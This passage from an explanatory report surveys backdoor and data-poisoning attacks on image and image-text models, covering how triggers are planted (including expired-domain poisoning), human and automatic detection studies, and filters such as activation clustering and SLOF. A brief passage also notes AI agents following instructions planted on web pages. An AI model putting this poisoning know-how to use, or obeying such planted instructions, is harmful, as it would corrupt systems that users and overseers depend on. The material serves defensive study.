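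Further training makes a backdoor's effect less predictable for the attacker. In the Swedish sign experiment, the backdoor survived but no longer made the model give one chosen answer. An attacker who publishes a general-purpose model also usually does not know which labels its users will need.

Security agencies and companies now treat data and models as part of the software supply chain. *Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and saved model weights could lead coding agents to run malicious code. The US National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies issued joint guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025), on protecting the data used to build and run AI systems. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the recommended measures include provenance checks, digital signatures and source authentication for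 all third-party datasets, and using vendors who verify the integrity of what they supply. These measures mostly establish who supplied something and whether it changed on the way, so they would stop the expired-domain attack but not a trusted supplier's mistake.

### Getting the trigger to the running model

An attacker using a digitally pasted patch has to change pixel values after the camera takes the picture and before the model receives it. How hard that is depends on who supplies the input.

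If a service accepts uploads, as a content filter or malware scanner might, an attacker can add the trigger to a file before submitting it. In a car, the pixels travel from the camera to the model inside the vehicle, so an attacker would have to break into that system to edit them. An attacker with that access would hardly need a backdoor, because someone who can paste a yellow square onto a stop sign in the video could paste a speed limit sign over it instead. Attacks on cameras therefore need a physical trigger, and high success rates for digital patches are most relevant to services that accept files from strangers.

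The 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues measured how often outsiders have the two kinds of access a backdoor attack needs, to the training data and to the inputs of the running model. They could access the training data in 6.6 per cent of cases, and both in 4.7 per cent. Nearly half of the participants (48.1 per cent) said that outsiders could not query their model at all.

The figure of 4.7 per cent probably underestimates exposure. It counts direct access to the final training set but leaves out poisoned models and public data that an attacker poisons before a company collects them. Among participants whose training data were closed to outsiders, 10 per cent drew more than three quarters of those data from public sources, while 47.1 per cent used none. It is also unclear how someone who runs a street camera would answer a question about outside access to inputs, since any passer-by can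 put an object in front of the lens.

The same survey suggests that researchers often assume attackers can alter more of the training data than is realistic. Of 32 backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with their results, 20 altered between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data. Few participants took that share of their data from public sources; most took either less or much more. Expired domains costing $1,000 covered about 0.05 per cent of LAION-400M, a two-hundredth of the lowest rate in that range. Experiments with very low poison rates are a better guide to what an attacker who buys such domains could do.

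### What practitioners report

Practitioners worried about poisoning before they had much experience of it. When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations in 2020 which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning, more than any other. Four chose backdoored models and none chose an attack on the machine learning supply chain. The researchers suspected that poisoning ranked first because of the fame of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post abuse in 2016. Only three of the 25 organisations that answered said they secured their machine learning systems. The sample included few businesses with physical products such as cars or drones, so it is weak evidence of how much organisations worry about attacks that use objects placed in front of cameras.

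In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, only five of 139 participants described actual attacks specific to machine learning, and two of those attacks were poisoning. One was the labelling sabotage, and the other, described only vaguely, involved retraining systems to give false outputs. Another participant described something that looked like poisoning but came from a badly configured filter, which had let one family of malware dominate the training data.

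Those who dismissed poisoning most often said that nobody outside the organisation could reach their data. Others doubted that an attacker would have a motive, or relied on manual checks of the data. The first argument is a good one for a hospital that collects its own clinical data, but it is weaker for a company that starts from a downloaded model, because the weights may already be poisoned.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* and found that those with a security background were more concerned about attacks, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. With so few respondents, this is at most a hint.

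### No confirmed case in a deployed system

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using a visible trigger backdoor against a deployed system. NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world and lists three documented examples: Tay, the VirusTotal submissions, and campaigns that sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. None of these involved a visible trigger, and all three systems kept learning from what users sent them after release, so the attackers did not have to plant data in a dataset in advance.

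Carlini and colleagues looked for attacks through expired domains by searching for domains whose owners and images had both changed. In CC3M, they found one, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, where they examined a sample of the millions of domains with altered images. This is fairly good evidence that nobody had used the method on a large scale in those two datasets by 2022, but it does not cover other datasets or other routes of attack.

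The research organisation MITRE runs ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems. Since October 2025, it has graded each technique as feasible (it worked in research), demonstrated (it worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system) or realized (an attacker used it in a real incident) (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). The BadNets results would count as feasible. ATLAS also includes real attacks, such as one on a tax authority's face recognition system that led to losses of more than $77 million, though MITRE describes that case as an adversarial attack, not a backdoor.

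Attackers may have easier options. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogued 199 incidents involving AI agents, models that carry out tasks using other software. The most common cause, with 82 incidents, was an agent following instructions from an untrusted source, such as text on a web page. An attacker can plant such instructions without touching the training data. Researchers had demonstrated most of these attacks. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild, 62 had no attacker. Some people who do poison data have no use for a trigger. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make models useless for everyone.

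The lack of confirmed cases is much weaker evidence against rare, targeted attacks than against widespread ones. If many attackers were using visible triggers against popular services, somebody would probably have noticed the repeated pattern by now, but a single use against one camera could easily have gone unrecorded. One wrong answer from a backdoored model looks like an ordinary mistake, and even if an investigator found a suspicious association in the model, it might be a natural backdoor. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) found that the reporting of AI security incidents lacked practical standards, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists attacks on the integrity of models among those without clear procedures for detection or attribution.

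## Whether people notice the trigger

In many papers on subtle triggers, researchers assume that a person checking the data would catch a visible one. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, argued that BadNets-style attacks are "not very practical" because the victim can find the wrong label or the patch by looking through the training images. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, also assume that people can easily spot a patch. Neither team tested whether people notice these triggers.

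The argument applies mainly to training data, because in many systems, such as cars, nobody looks at the inputs while the model is running. Saha and colleagues hid their trigger only in the training pictures. They pasted it on in plain view when the model was in use, because by then it might be too late to defend the model.

### The wrong label

In a dirty-label attack, a reviewer who compares pictures with labels can see the mismatch without knowing anything about backdoors. An attacker using a plain patch cannot easily avoid this mismatch. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* tested pasting the patch only on correctly labelled pictures, and the attack mostly failed. Even at 25 per cent poisoning, only one class had a success rate above 50 per cent.

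However, datasets that nobody has poisoned also contain many wrong labels. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, cite error rates of 3.3 per cent across ten image datasets and 6 per cent in ImageNet's validation set. At 3.3 per cent, a set of 50,000 pictures would contain 1,650 accidental errors, far more than the 100 poisoned pictures that some attacks use. A reviewer who found one mislabelled stop sign would probably assume that a labeller had made a mistake.

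The reviewer can still help without recognising the attack. Deleting the picture removes one poisoned example. Correcting the label may be better, because a stop sign with a yellow square and the label "stop" teaches the model to ignore the square. Either fix works only for pictures that somebody checks.

### Tests with plain patches

Liu and colleagues ran the largest human study of whether people notice triggers. They recreated 20 published attacks, half backdoors and half adversarial examples, on six image datasets. Computer science students at three institutions returned 1,526 questionnaires with 30,369 judgements in total. Each questionnaire showed 20 pictures or pairs of pictures, with the smallest enlarged to four times their original size.

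The experiment had three versions. In the first, students saw each picture next to the original and judged whether the two were identical. In the second, they saw three clean pictures from the same dataset and then judged new pictures one at a time. In the third, they had no clean pictures for reference.

Two papers on other kinds of trigger also tested a plain patch for comparison. *WaNet* (2021) made a patched copy of each of 25 traffic sign pictures, explained the attack to 40 people, and asked them to sort all 50 pictures into genuine and altered. *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) showed 22 people pictures of faces, some with a white square in the bottom right corner.

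| Study | What participants had to go on | Patched pictures spotted | Clean pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The original beside each picture | 92.7% | 5.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | Three clean examples | 89.0% | 12.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Nothing | about 90% | 23.7% |
| *WaNet* | A briefing on the attack | 91.3% | 6.1% |
| *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* | Not described | 61.4% | 2.3% |

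Most of these results support Saha and colleagues' argument. People who are looking for a patch usually find it, even without the original for comparison. In the Liu study, people detected the most conspicuous square about 99 per cent of the time in all three versions.

The face study is the exception. Its percentages are all multiples of 1/44, so there were probably only 44 answers per method, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Even the top of that range is well below 89 per cent. One likely reason for the lower figure is that participants were looking at the faces and the square was in the corner.

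Patch size also affects whether people notice a trigger. The patches in the Liu study covered between 1.5 and 14 per cent of the picture on average. The white square in the face study measured 20 × 20 pixels, or about 0.4 per cent of a 300 × 300 picture, the size used in some of that paper's other tests. Liu and colleagues also found that small patches went unnoticed more often on larger pictures. Small patches can still work. In 2023 experiments by Abad and colleagues, patches covering at most 0.64 per cent of the picture reached success rates of 99 per cent. Detection rates of around 90 per cent may therefore be too optimistic for the smallest patches that a model can learn.

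False alarms varied with the dataset. On ImageNet photographs, students wrongly flagged fewer than 5.5 per cent of clean pictures in every version. On MNIST-M, which places handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, they wrongly flagged 48.8 per cent when they had no clean examples and 30.3 per cent when they had three. Providing a few clean examples is an easy way to help a reviewer who doesn't know the dataset.

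The same study casts doubt on the claim by Saha and colleagues that their poisoned pictures, which contain faint noise instead of a patch, are "almost impossible to detect by manual inspection". Liu and colleagues included this method in a group of three noise-based backdoors, and the students noticed 70 to 80 per cent of the pictures in that group.

### Triggers that fit the scene

People notice a visible trigger much less often when it looks like an ordinary part of the picture. One attack in the Liu study applied an Instagram-style photo filter. Students noticed the change 98.6 per cent of the time with the original beside it, but only 33 to 39 per cent without it. In the face study, participants flagged 13.6 per cent of faces whose trigger was an altered smile, compared with 61.4 per cent of those with the white square.

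Wang and colleagues tested whether people could recognise objects that software had added to a photograph. They showed 40 participants ten pictures of dogs with an added harness, mixed with ten of dogs that really wore one, and asked them to tell the two kinds apart. Participants were wrong in 51.3 per cent of their 800 answers, about the rate expected from guessing.

This is good evidence that the added harnesses looked real, but weaker evidence about whether a reviewer would catch the attack. Participants judged the pictures and not the labels, and in this attack the poisoned training pictures also have the wrong label. A reviewer who saw a poodle labelled "beagle" could reject the picture without considering the harness. The test did not include a plain patch.

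Xiang and colleagues instead showed 20 participants groups of five pictures, told them about typical triggers, and asked them to find the one poisoned picture in each group. The participants chose wrongly 80.2 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be wrong 80 per cent of the time, so this result, like the 51.3 per cent result, is close to chance. The trigger in this study was meant to be invisible, so the result is not evidence about visible triggers.

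Attack papers often use numerical measures of image similarity instead of human tests, but these measures are a poor substitute. Liu and colleagues compared 24 of them with the students' answers. Eleven correlated strongly with detection when students could see the original image, but none did when students could not see it. Most real reviewers cannot see the original either.

### Repetition gives a fixed trigger away

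A reviewer can also notice a trigger because it keeps appearing. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, studied this with three software engineers, each with at least four years of Python experience. The engineers reviewed three sets of 375 code samples from training data in which 5 per cent of the samples were poisoned. They knew what data poisoning was but not what the triggers looked like.

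| Trigger | Poisoned samples found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| The same piece of useless code every time | 100% | 44 minutes |
| Useless code that varied between samples | 88.9% | 67 minutes |
| Changed variable names, different in each sample | 4.5% | 126 minutes |

In interviews afterwards, one engineer described skimming the code and noticing that the same error-handling statement had appeared three times. The engineer then searched in the editor for every other copy. Another found some of the varied code suspicious but had to reread the samples because there was no fixed text to search for. In the set with changed variable names, one engineer ended up flagging whatever looked messy. About 97 per cent of the samples that the three engineers flagged in that set seem to have been clean.

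Three engineers are too few for precise percentages, but their interviews help explain the result. No one recognised the fixed trigger until it had appeared several times, as it did at a poison rate of 5 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, a set of 375 samples has a less than 1 per cent chance of containing three or more copies. Two of the engineers also expected the changed names to be very difficult to find at a lower poison rate.

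A patch pasted on a photograph is easier to notice the first time than a line of code, because it looks out of place on its own. Finding the other copies is harder than it is with code, because text search does not work on pictures. Some automatic filters can find them by comparing pictures or the model's internal activity.

### From twenty pictures to a whole dataset

All of these tests were easier than ordinary data review. Participants knew they were looking for altered items and saw them often. Half the pictures in *WaNet*'s test were altered, as were about nine in ten of the pairs in the side-by-side version of the Liu study. None of the papers describes a deadline or a daily quota. A reviewer who mainly checks that boxes fit around cars, and who might see one poisoned picture in a thousand, has much less reason to look closely at a small square in the corner.

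Liu and colleagues also posted 200 questionnaires on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, paying $0.50 each and accepting only workers with approval rates above 95 per cent. As a check, each questionnaire included two pairs of identical pictures and two pairs of completely different ones. The workers called both kinds "different" about half the time, so their answers were almost random, and the researchers gave up on this part of the study. A company that hires data reviewers in the same way could get equally unreliable work without knowing it, unless it adds similar checks.

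Large datasets also force reviewers to look at only a sample. Suppose a share p of the pictures is poisoned, and a reviewer checks n pictures at random and recognises every poisoned one. The chance of finding at least one is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Poison rate | Chance after 100 pictures | Chance after 1,000 pictures | Pictures needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | about 300 |
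| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | about 30,000 |

The number of pictures a reviewer needs to inspect is roughly three divided by the poison rate. It does not depend on the dataset's size, provided the dataset is much larger than the sample. Poison rates are 10 per cent or more in many laboratory papers, and at those rates a reviewer could expect to find a poisoned picture within the first thirty.

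Sampling is also practical at some lower rates. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $1,000 would have bought expired domains hosting about 0.05 per cent of the pictures in LAION-400M. If every picture on those domains had a trigger, a reviewer would need to check about 6,000 pictures for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Students in the Liu study took a median of 66 seconds for 20 single pictures, or 3.3 seconds each, so 6,000 would take five and a half hours at that speed. However, if only 1,000 pictures in the dataset were poisoned, as in Carlini and colleagues' own test attack, the reviewer would need to check 1.2 million pictures for the same chance, which would take about 1,100 hours.

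Reviewers miss some poisoned pictures, so p has to be multiplied by the share they recognise. If they recognise 61.4 per cent, as in the face study, the chance of finding at least one poisoned picture among 100 falls from 63 to 46 per cent at a poison rate of 1 per cent. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, the number of pictures they must check for a 95 per cent chance rises from 30,000 to about 49,000.

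As with automatic filters, false alarms are a bigger problem at low poison rates. A random sample of 30,000 pictures with a 0.01 per cent poison rate contains about three poisoned ones, while a reviewer with the 12.5 per cent false alarm rate from the Liu study would flag more than 3,700 clean ones. Even a reviewer who flagged all three poisoned pictures might not realise that they differed from the other flagged pictures, especially if hours of work separated them.

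### Ranking and heat maps

Software can help by ranking pictures so that a person checks the most suspicious ones first. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* tested a simple version of this with a classifier trained on 1,024 pictures known to be clean. The researchers ran the classifier on a training set of 50,000 pictures, 100 of which were poisoned and had wrong labels. They ranked the pictures by loss, so the ones whose labels the classifier gave the lowest probability came first. The top 300 contained about 20 poisoned pictures, while a random 300 would contain 0.6 on average.

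A reviewer who sees 20 copies of the same patch in one afternoon has a good chance of noticing both the repetition and the wrong labels. The other 80 poisoned pictures would still be in the dataset, so the reviewer would have to search for the patch or discard the data. Abbasi and colleagues recommend other scores for the same purpose, such as estimates of how strongly each example influences the trained model. A ranking helps less against clean-label poisoning, because the labels are correct and the reviewer has to notice the patch itself.

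Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, could do some of this sorting. Wang and colleagues describe an existing data-cleaning defence that uses one to look for pictures that do not match their labels. They also used such models to check whether an added object was present and looked natural. A reviewer could run similar checks on a downloaded dataset, but a model used to judge whether pictures look natural may well accept a harness that also fooled people.

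Reviewers could also look at heat maps showing which parts of a picture influenced the model's answer. In the face study, the heat maps for patched pictures mostly highlighted the bottom right corner, outside the face. Reviewers would have good reason to question why a model for detecting fake faces relied on that area. For the smile trigger, the heat maps highlighted the mouth, which would not look strange. *WaNet* also reports that heat maps easily expose patches.

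In both papers, though, the researchers already knew which pictures had triggers. They did not measure whether heat maps help reviewers find more poisoned pictures. A reviewer also needs a model that has already learned the backdoor and a picture that activates it. Even then, an odd heat map may reveal a natural backdoor rather than a planted one. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) notes that researchers mostly use improvised methods instead of standard tests to evaluate tools for explaining models.

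People have been tested on a related task, working out a trigger from pictures that software generates by analysing the model. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes an earlier benchmark in which online workers looked at such pictures and chose the trigger from eight options. They were right 49 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. The software helped, but a defender with a suspect model would not have a list of eight options. The competition's own triggers included ordinary objects such as forks, apples and doughnuts.

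## Automatic filtering of training data

A data filter can score every picture in a training set, while a human reviewer can check only a sample of a large one. With most filters, the defender first trains a model on the suspect data, then runs every training picture through it and records the values in one of its later layers. These values form the picture's feature vector, which summarises what the model has detected in the picture. The filter flags pictures whose feature vectors stand apart from the others. The defender then removes those pictures and trains a new model on the rest, which can double the computation needed for training.

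### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, observed that a backdoored model gives the target label to clean and poisoned pictures for different reasons. It labels a real speed limit sign correctly because of features that speed limit signs share, but gives a poisoned stop sign the same label because of the features of a stop sign plus those of the sticky note. This difference should be visible in the last hidden layer, just before the model's output.

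The filter processes the pictures one label at a time and compresses each picture's feature vector to ten numbers. It then splits the pictures into two groups with k-means clustering. This method places two centre points, assigns each picture to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The defender does not need any pictures already known to be clean.

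Because k-means always produces two groups, even from a clean class, the defender still has to decide whether either group is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

- **Size.** Clean classes split roughly in half, or 70 to 30 at worst. A digit class with 15 per cent poison split 85 to 15.
- **Separation.** The silhouette score measures how cleanly two groups separate. Clean classes scored at most 0.11, and eight of ten poisoned classes scored at least 0.13, but the other two scored only 0.10 and 0.09.
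- **Retraining.** The defender trains a new model without the suspicious group and uses it to classify that group. If the new model mostly gives those pictures some other label, such as "stop", the group is probably poisoned.

Retraining was the most reliable test. It divides the number of pictures that kept their training label after retraining by the number that received the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.54 for clean ones. The test also took the most computation, because it adds another training run.

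On MNIST with 10 per cent poison, the clustering sorted 99.97 per cent of pictures correctly. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6 per cent correctly, so the filter depends on the model having learned the trigger. On US road signs with a sticky note as the trigger, the clustering made no mistakes. But the road sign tests provide little evidence about low poison rates, because the backdoor did not work at 10 per cent or less and at least 15 per cent of the class was therefore poisoned.

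The groups also help human reviewers. Chen and colleagues suggest shrinking the pictures in a group and showing them together as a mosaic. A reviewer could hardly miss the repetition in the road-sign test, where the poisoned mosaic was full of stop signs with notes on them, all labelled as speed limits.

The method works less well when the trigger barely changes the features. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, where a related clustering method separated the two groups poorly. Natural backdoors are also hard to detect this way. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared silhouette scores for clean image sets and sets that included natural triggers, and found that the two ranges overlapped heavily.

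Uneven class sizes are a more common problem, since real datasets rarely have the same number of pictures in every class. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, made nine of the ten MNIST classes small and used the large one as the target. Activation clustering found 61.8 per cent of the poisoned pictures when the large class was twice the size of the others, but only 0.1 per cent when it was 200 times the size. The researchers attribute this to large classes dominating the statistics that such filters use. Uneven classes also made the attack more successful.

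Researchers still use two-group clustering in new defences. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) applies it to models that learn a series of tasks and generally treats the more tightly packed group as suspicious.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each picture a score instead of sorting pictures into groups. For each label, their filter averages the feature vectors and subtracts the average from each one. It then finds the direction in which the centred vectors spread out most, known as the top singular vector. The score is

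score(x) = ((f(x) − f̄) · v)²

where f(x) is the picture's feature vector, f̄ is the average for its label and v is the top singular vector. The score is high if the picture lies far from the average along that direction. The filter removes the highest-scoring pictures, and the defender retrains on the rest.

This works because the gap between clean and poisoned pictures adds to the spread. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the averages of the two groups are a distance D apart, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between the averages. Suppose D is 10 and the natural variance among clean pictures is at most 4 in any direction. With 10 per cent poison, the gap adds 9, so the direction of greatest spread points roughly from the clean pictures to the poisoned ones. With 1 per cent, it adds only about 1, and the direction of greatest spread may instead reflect a natural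 difference, such as between light and dark cars.

Tran and colleagues proved that the filter can separate the groups if D² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance in any direction within either group. This guarantee requires a gap of at least about 7.7σ at 10 per cent poison and 24σ at 1 per cent, but the filter may still work with a smaller gap.

The filter was tested on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to a class of 5,000, with a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. In one test, the poisoned pictures were 500 planes with an added grey pixel and the label "bird", and the model trained on them classified 89.8 per cent of planes with the trigger as birds. The filter removed all but seven of the poisoned pictures, and after retraining the rate fell to 1.5 per cent, close to the 1.2 per cent for a model trained on clean data.

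The filter missed more poisoned pictures when the model had learned the trigger less well. Among attacks with 250 poisoned pictures, it missed 57 when the success rate before filtering was 74.2 per cent, 24 when it was 83.3 per cent, and none when it was 98.6 per cent. This pattern is reassuring for the defender, because the poisoned pictures that are hardest to find also tend to do the least harm. Even when the model was retrained with the 57 missed pictures still in the data, the attack's success rate was only 2.0 per cent.

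The main practical difficulty is deciding how many pictures to remove. The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned pictures, and the filter removes one and a half times that number from every class, because the defender doesn't know the target label. With a limit of 500, it would remove 7,500 of 50,500 pictures, at least 7,000 of them clean. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed in these tests, but removing that many from each class would leave too few pictures in a dataset with small classes.

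Later results were worse. Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 1.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 and trained a model that classified only 19.9 per cent of triggered pictures correctly. Filtering the training data with spectral signatures and retraining raised that accuracy to 31.0 per cent, but with activation clustering it was 19.7 per cent. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses the projection from spectral signatures, without squaring it, and flags pictures that score well above the mean.

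### Frequency analysis of images

A filter can also examine the picture itself, without a model trained on the suspect data. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) used the discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG compression. The transform describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies represent gradual changes, such as the shading across a sky, and high frequencies represent abrupt ones. Natural photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. A pasted patch has sharp edges unrelated to the surrounding pixels, so it adds high frequencies.

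The researchers made altered copies of clean pictures by adding random white or coloured blocks, noise, shadows, or a faint overlay of another picture. They then transformed both the originals and the copies and trained a small classifier to tell them apart. The training data did not include the triggers used in the test.

Across eight kinds of trigger and three datasets, the classifier detected 98.5 per cent of triggered pictures on average. For the plain white square, the rate was between 90.5 and 96.9 per cent, depending on the dataset. A similar classifier that worked on ordinary pixels detected only 1.4 per cent of white squares on CIFAR-10.

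The test conditions favoured the filter. The researchers had a full clean training set similar to the test pictures, which a defender with a suspect dataset usually lacks. Half of the test pictures had triggers, a far higher share than a real dataset would contain. The accuracy figures imply false positive rates of about 2.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, 1.4 per cent on celebrity faces and 12 per cent on German traffic signs. In a set of 50,000 traffic signs with 500 poisoned by a white square, the filter would catch about 460 of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flag about 6,000 clean ones.

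The classifier raises more false alarms when it is trained on clean pictures from another source. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and applied it to the traffic signs, it still caught nearly all the white squares but wrongly flagged about 63 per cent of clean signs. Further training with 100 clean traffic signs reduced this to about 17 per cent. A defender would therefore need at least a small clean sample from the same source, and might still lose about a sixth of the good data.

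### Backdoors in image-text models

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both examine the examples of one label at a time, so they do not suit data without labels. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, learns from pictures with captions instead of labels. One network turns each picture into a vector called an embedding, and another turns each caption into one. Training moves the embeddings of matching pictures and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a banana", and chooses the one whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

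The pictures and captions usually come from the web without human review. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) tested how few poisoned pairs an attacker would need. They used Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a dataset of three million pictures, and poisoned 300 of them, or 0.01 per cent. Each poisoned picture had a checkerboard patch covering about half a per cent of its area and a caption that mentioned the target. The resulting models gave the target label to 50 per cent of pictures with the patch, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy on clean pictures.

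The number of poisoned pictures mattered more than their share of the dataset. A set of 300 poisoned pictures had about the same effect in a dataset of 50,000 as in one of three million, as measured by how similar the embeddings of triggered pictures were. Researchers have found the same pattern in language models. Model size also mattered. A model with one million parameters never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million learned it consistently.

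An attacker who buys expired domains can poison 0.01 per cent of the training data, a small enough share that most human review would miss it.

### Finding poisoned pairs by their neighbours

The low poison rate helps filters that look for pictures far from their nearest neighbours. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that CLIP places triggered pictures close together and far from everything else. At a poison rate of 0.01 per cent, a random batch of about 2,000 pictures will usually contain no more than one poisoned picture. If the filter compares pictures only within each batch, the poisoned picture's nearest neighbours are clean and far away.

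Statisticians have had methods for finding such isolated points for decades. One that worked well here was the simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF, which compares a point's distance from its neighbours with the neighbours' own distances from theirs:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ dₖ(q) / dₖ(o)

Here q is the picture under test, dₖ(q) is the distance from q to its k-th nearest neighbour, and the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o. The researchers set k to 16. If q is 0.8 from its sixteenth nearest neighbour, and each of its neighbours is 0.4 from its own sixteenth nearest neighbour, every ratio is 2, so the score is 2. A picture in an evenly filled region scores about 1.

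The table gives results for SLOF on CC3M. The first column of figures is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The second is the false positive rate when the threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of poisoned images.

| Attack | Image network | Poisoned scores higher | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, new captions | ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 0.25% |
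| Patch, original captions | ResNet-50 | 97.1% | 11.2% |
| Patch, new captions | Vision transformer | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Patch, original captions | Vision transformer | 71.5% | 79.1% |

In the rows with original captions, the researchers put the patch only on pictures whose captions already mentioned the target, which makes this a clean-label attack. The attack in the last row had a success rate of only 19 per cent, so that result is less alarming than it looks. SLOF was also less accurate on vision transformers in general, but the researchers point out that a defender can filter the data with a ResNet and then train any other network on what remains.

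Even a false positive rate of 0.25 per cent produces many false alarms. The researchers could download only 2.3 million pairs because many links had expired. At a poison rate of 0.01 per cent, about 230 of these would be poisoned, and the filter would flag about 220 of them and about 5,700 clean pictures. Losing that many clean pictures from 2.3 million does little harm, so false alarms matter much less here than in a filter for a small dataset.

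Existing backdoor filters did worse. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which treats pictures with unusually low loss as suspicious, rated patched pictures as less suspicious than clean ones more often than not. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss is noisy in CLIP because it depends on which other pairs are in the same batch.

To test the filter as a defence, they removed the 10 per cent of pairs with the highest scores on a close variant of SLOF and trained new models on the rest. The patch's success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero, while clean accuracy fell from 17.0 to 16.2 per cent. Accuracy was low even before filtering because the dataset is small for CLIP and the test had 1,000 classes. Removing 1 per cent of pairs was enough to defend against the patch. The defence was weaker against an attack that used three triggers with different targets, which still succeeded 15 per cent of the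 time.

Scoring the dataset took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, compared with 4.1 hours for Anti-Backdoor Learning. The 15 minutes don't include training the first model, which took about 100 processor-hours, or roughly a day on the same four processors. The total computing time is still small for a company that would train such a model anyway.

SLOF is less reliable when poisoned pictures are common enough to be one another's neighbours. At a 10 per cent poison rate, its chance of ranking a poisoned picture above a clean one fell to 63 per cent. Increasing k, the number of neighbours considered, to 256 restored it to almost 100 per cent, because the neighbourhood then included pictures outside the poisoned cluster. An attacker is unlikely to control a tenth of a web dataset, so this weakness mainly matters for smaller collections.

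### The birthday cake

Huang and colleagues also ran their filter on CC3M without adding poison and examined the highest-scoring images. Some were placeholders for images that were no longer available, still paired with the original captions. A model learns nothing useful from such pairs, which helps explain why removing a tenth of the dataset did so little damage.

Others showed similar birthday cakes, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They appeared 798 times (in about 0.03 per cent of the dataset), more than twice the number of poisoned pictures Carlini and Terzis used.

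The researchers suspected a natural backdoor, so they tested their own model, trained on CC3M, and a public model trained on a larger dataset, Conceptual 12M. The public model came from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that reproduces CLIP. For each model, they searched for a pattern that would move any picture's embedding towards the cake caption. With these patterns added, 92.4 per cent of ImageNet test pictures matched the caption in their own model and 98.9 per cent in the OpenCLIP model.

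Such a search might find a pattern for almost any caption, as with an adversarial example. As a check, the researchers repeated it twice for "a photo of great white shark", and the patterns worked on only 45.4 and 13.1 per cent of pictures. This supports their conclusion, but the comparison was not quite fair because the cake search started from a picture of one of the cakes, while the shark searches started from random values. A test with several other captions, with each search starting from a matching picture, would be more convincing.

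Nobody appears to have planted the cakes, and a model that identifies birthday cakes too often poses little danger. The case matters more because researchers may wrongly assume that their data is clean. *CleanCLIP* (2023), which proposes a defence for models like CLIP, added triggers to a copy of CC3M that it assumed was clean.

### Why every filter needs an assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions. Most filters adapt statistical methods for removing corrupted points from a dataset. The guarantees of those methods depend on knowing something about the uncorrupted data, for instance that they follow a bell curve. No one has a comparable description of natural photographs. A dataset in which an attacker pasted hats onto cats could also be an honest dataset in which many of the cats wore hats, and no one can tell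 which it is from the pictures alone.

Each filter therefore adds an assumption of its own, and tends to fail where the assumption is false.

| Filter | What it assumes | Where the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Poisoned pictures form a separate group within their class | Natural backdoors; very uneven classes |
| Spectral signatures | Poison causes the greatest spread within the class | Few poisoned pictures in a varied class |
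| Frequency analysis | The trigger adds abrupt changes | Triggers with gradual changes |
| SLOF | Poisoned pictures have few poisoned neighbours | High poison rates |

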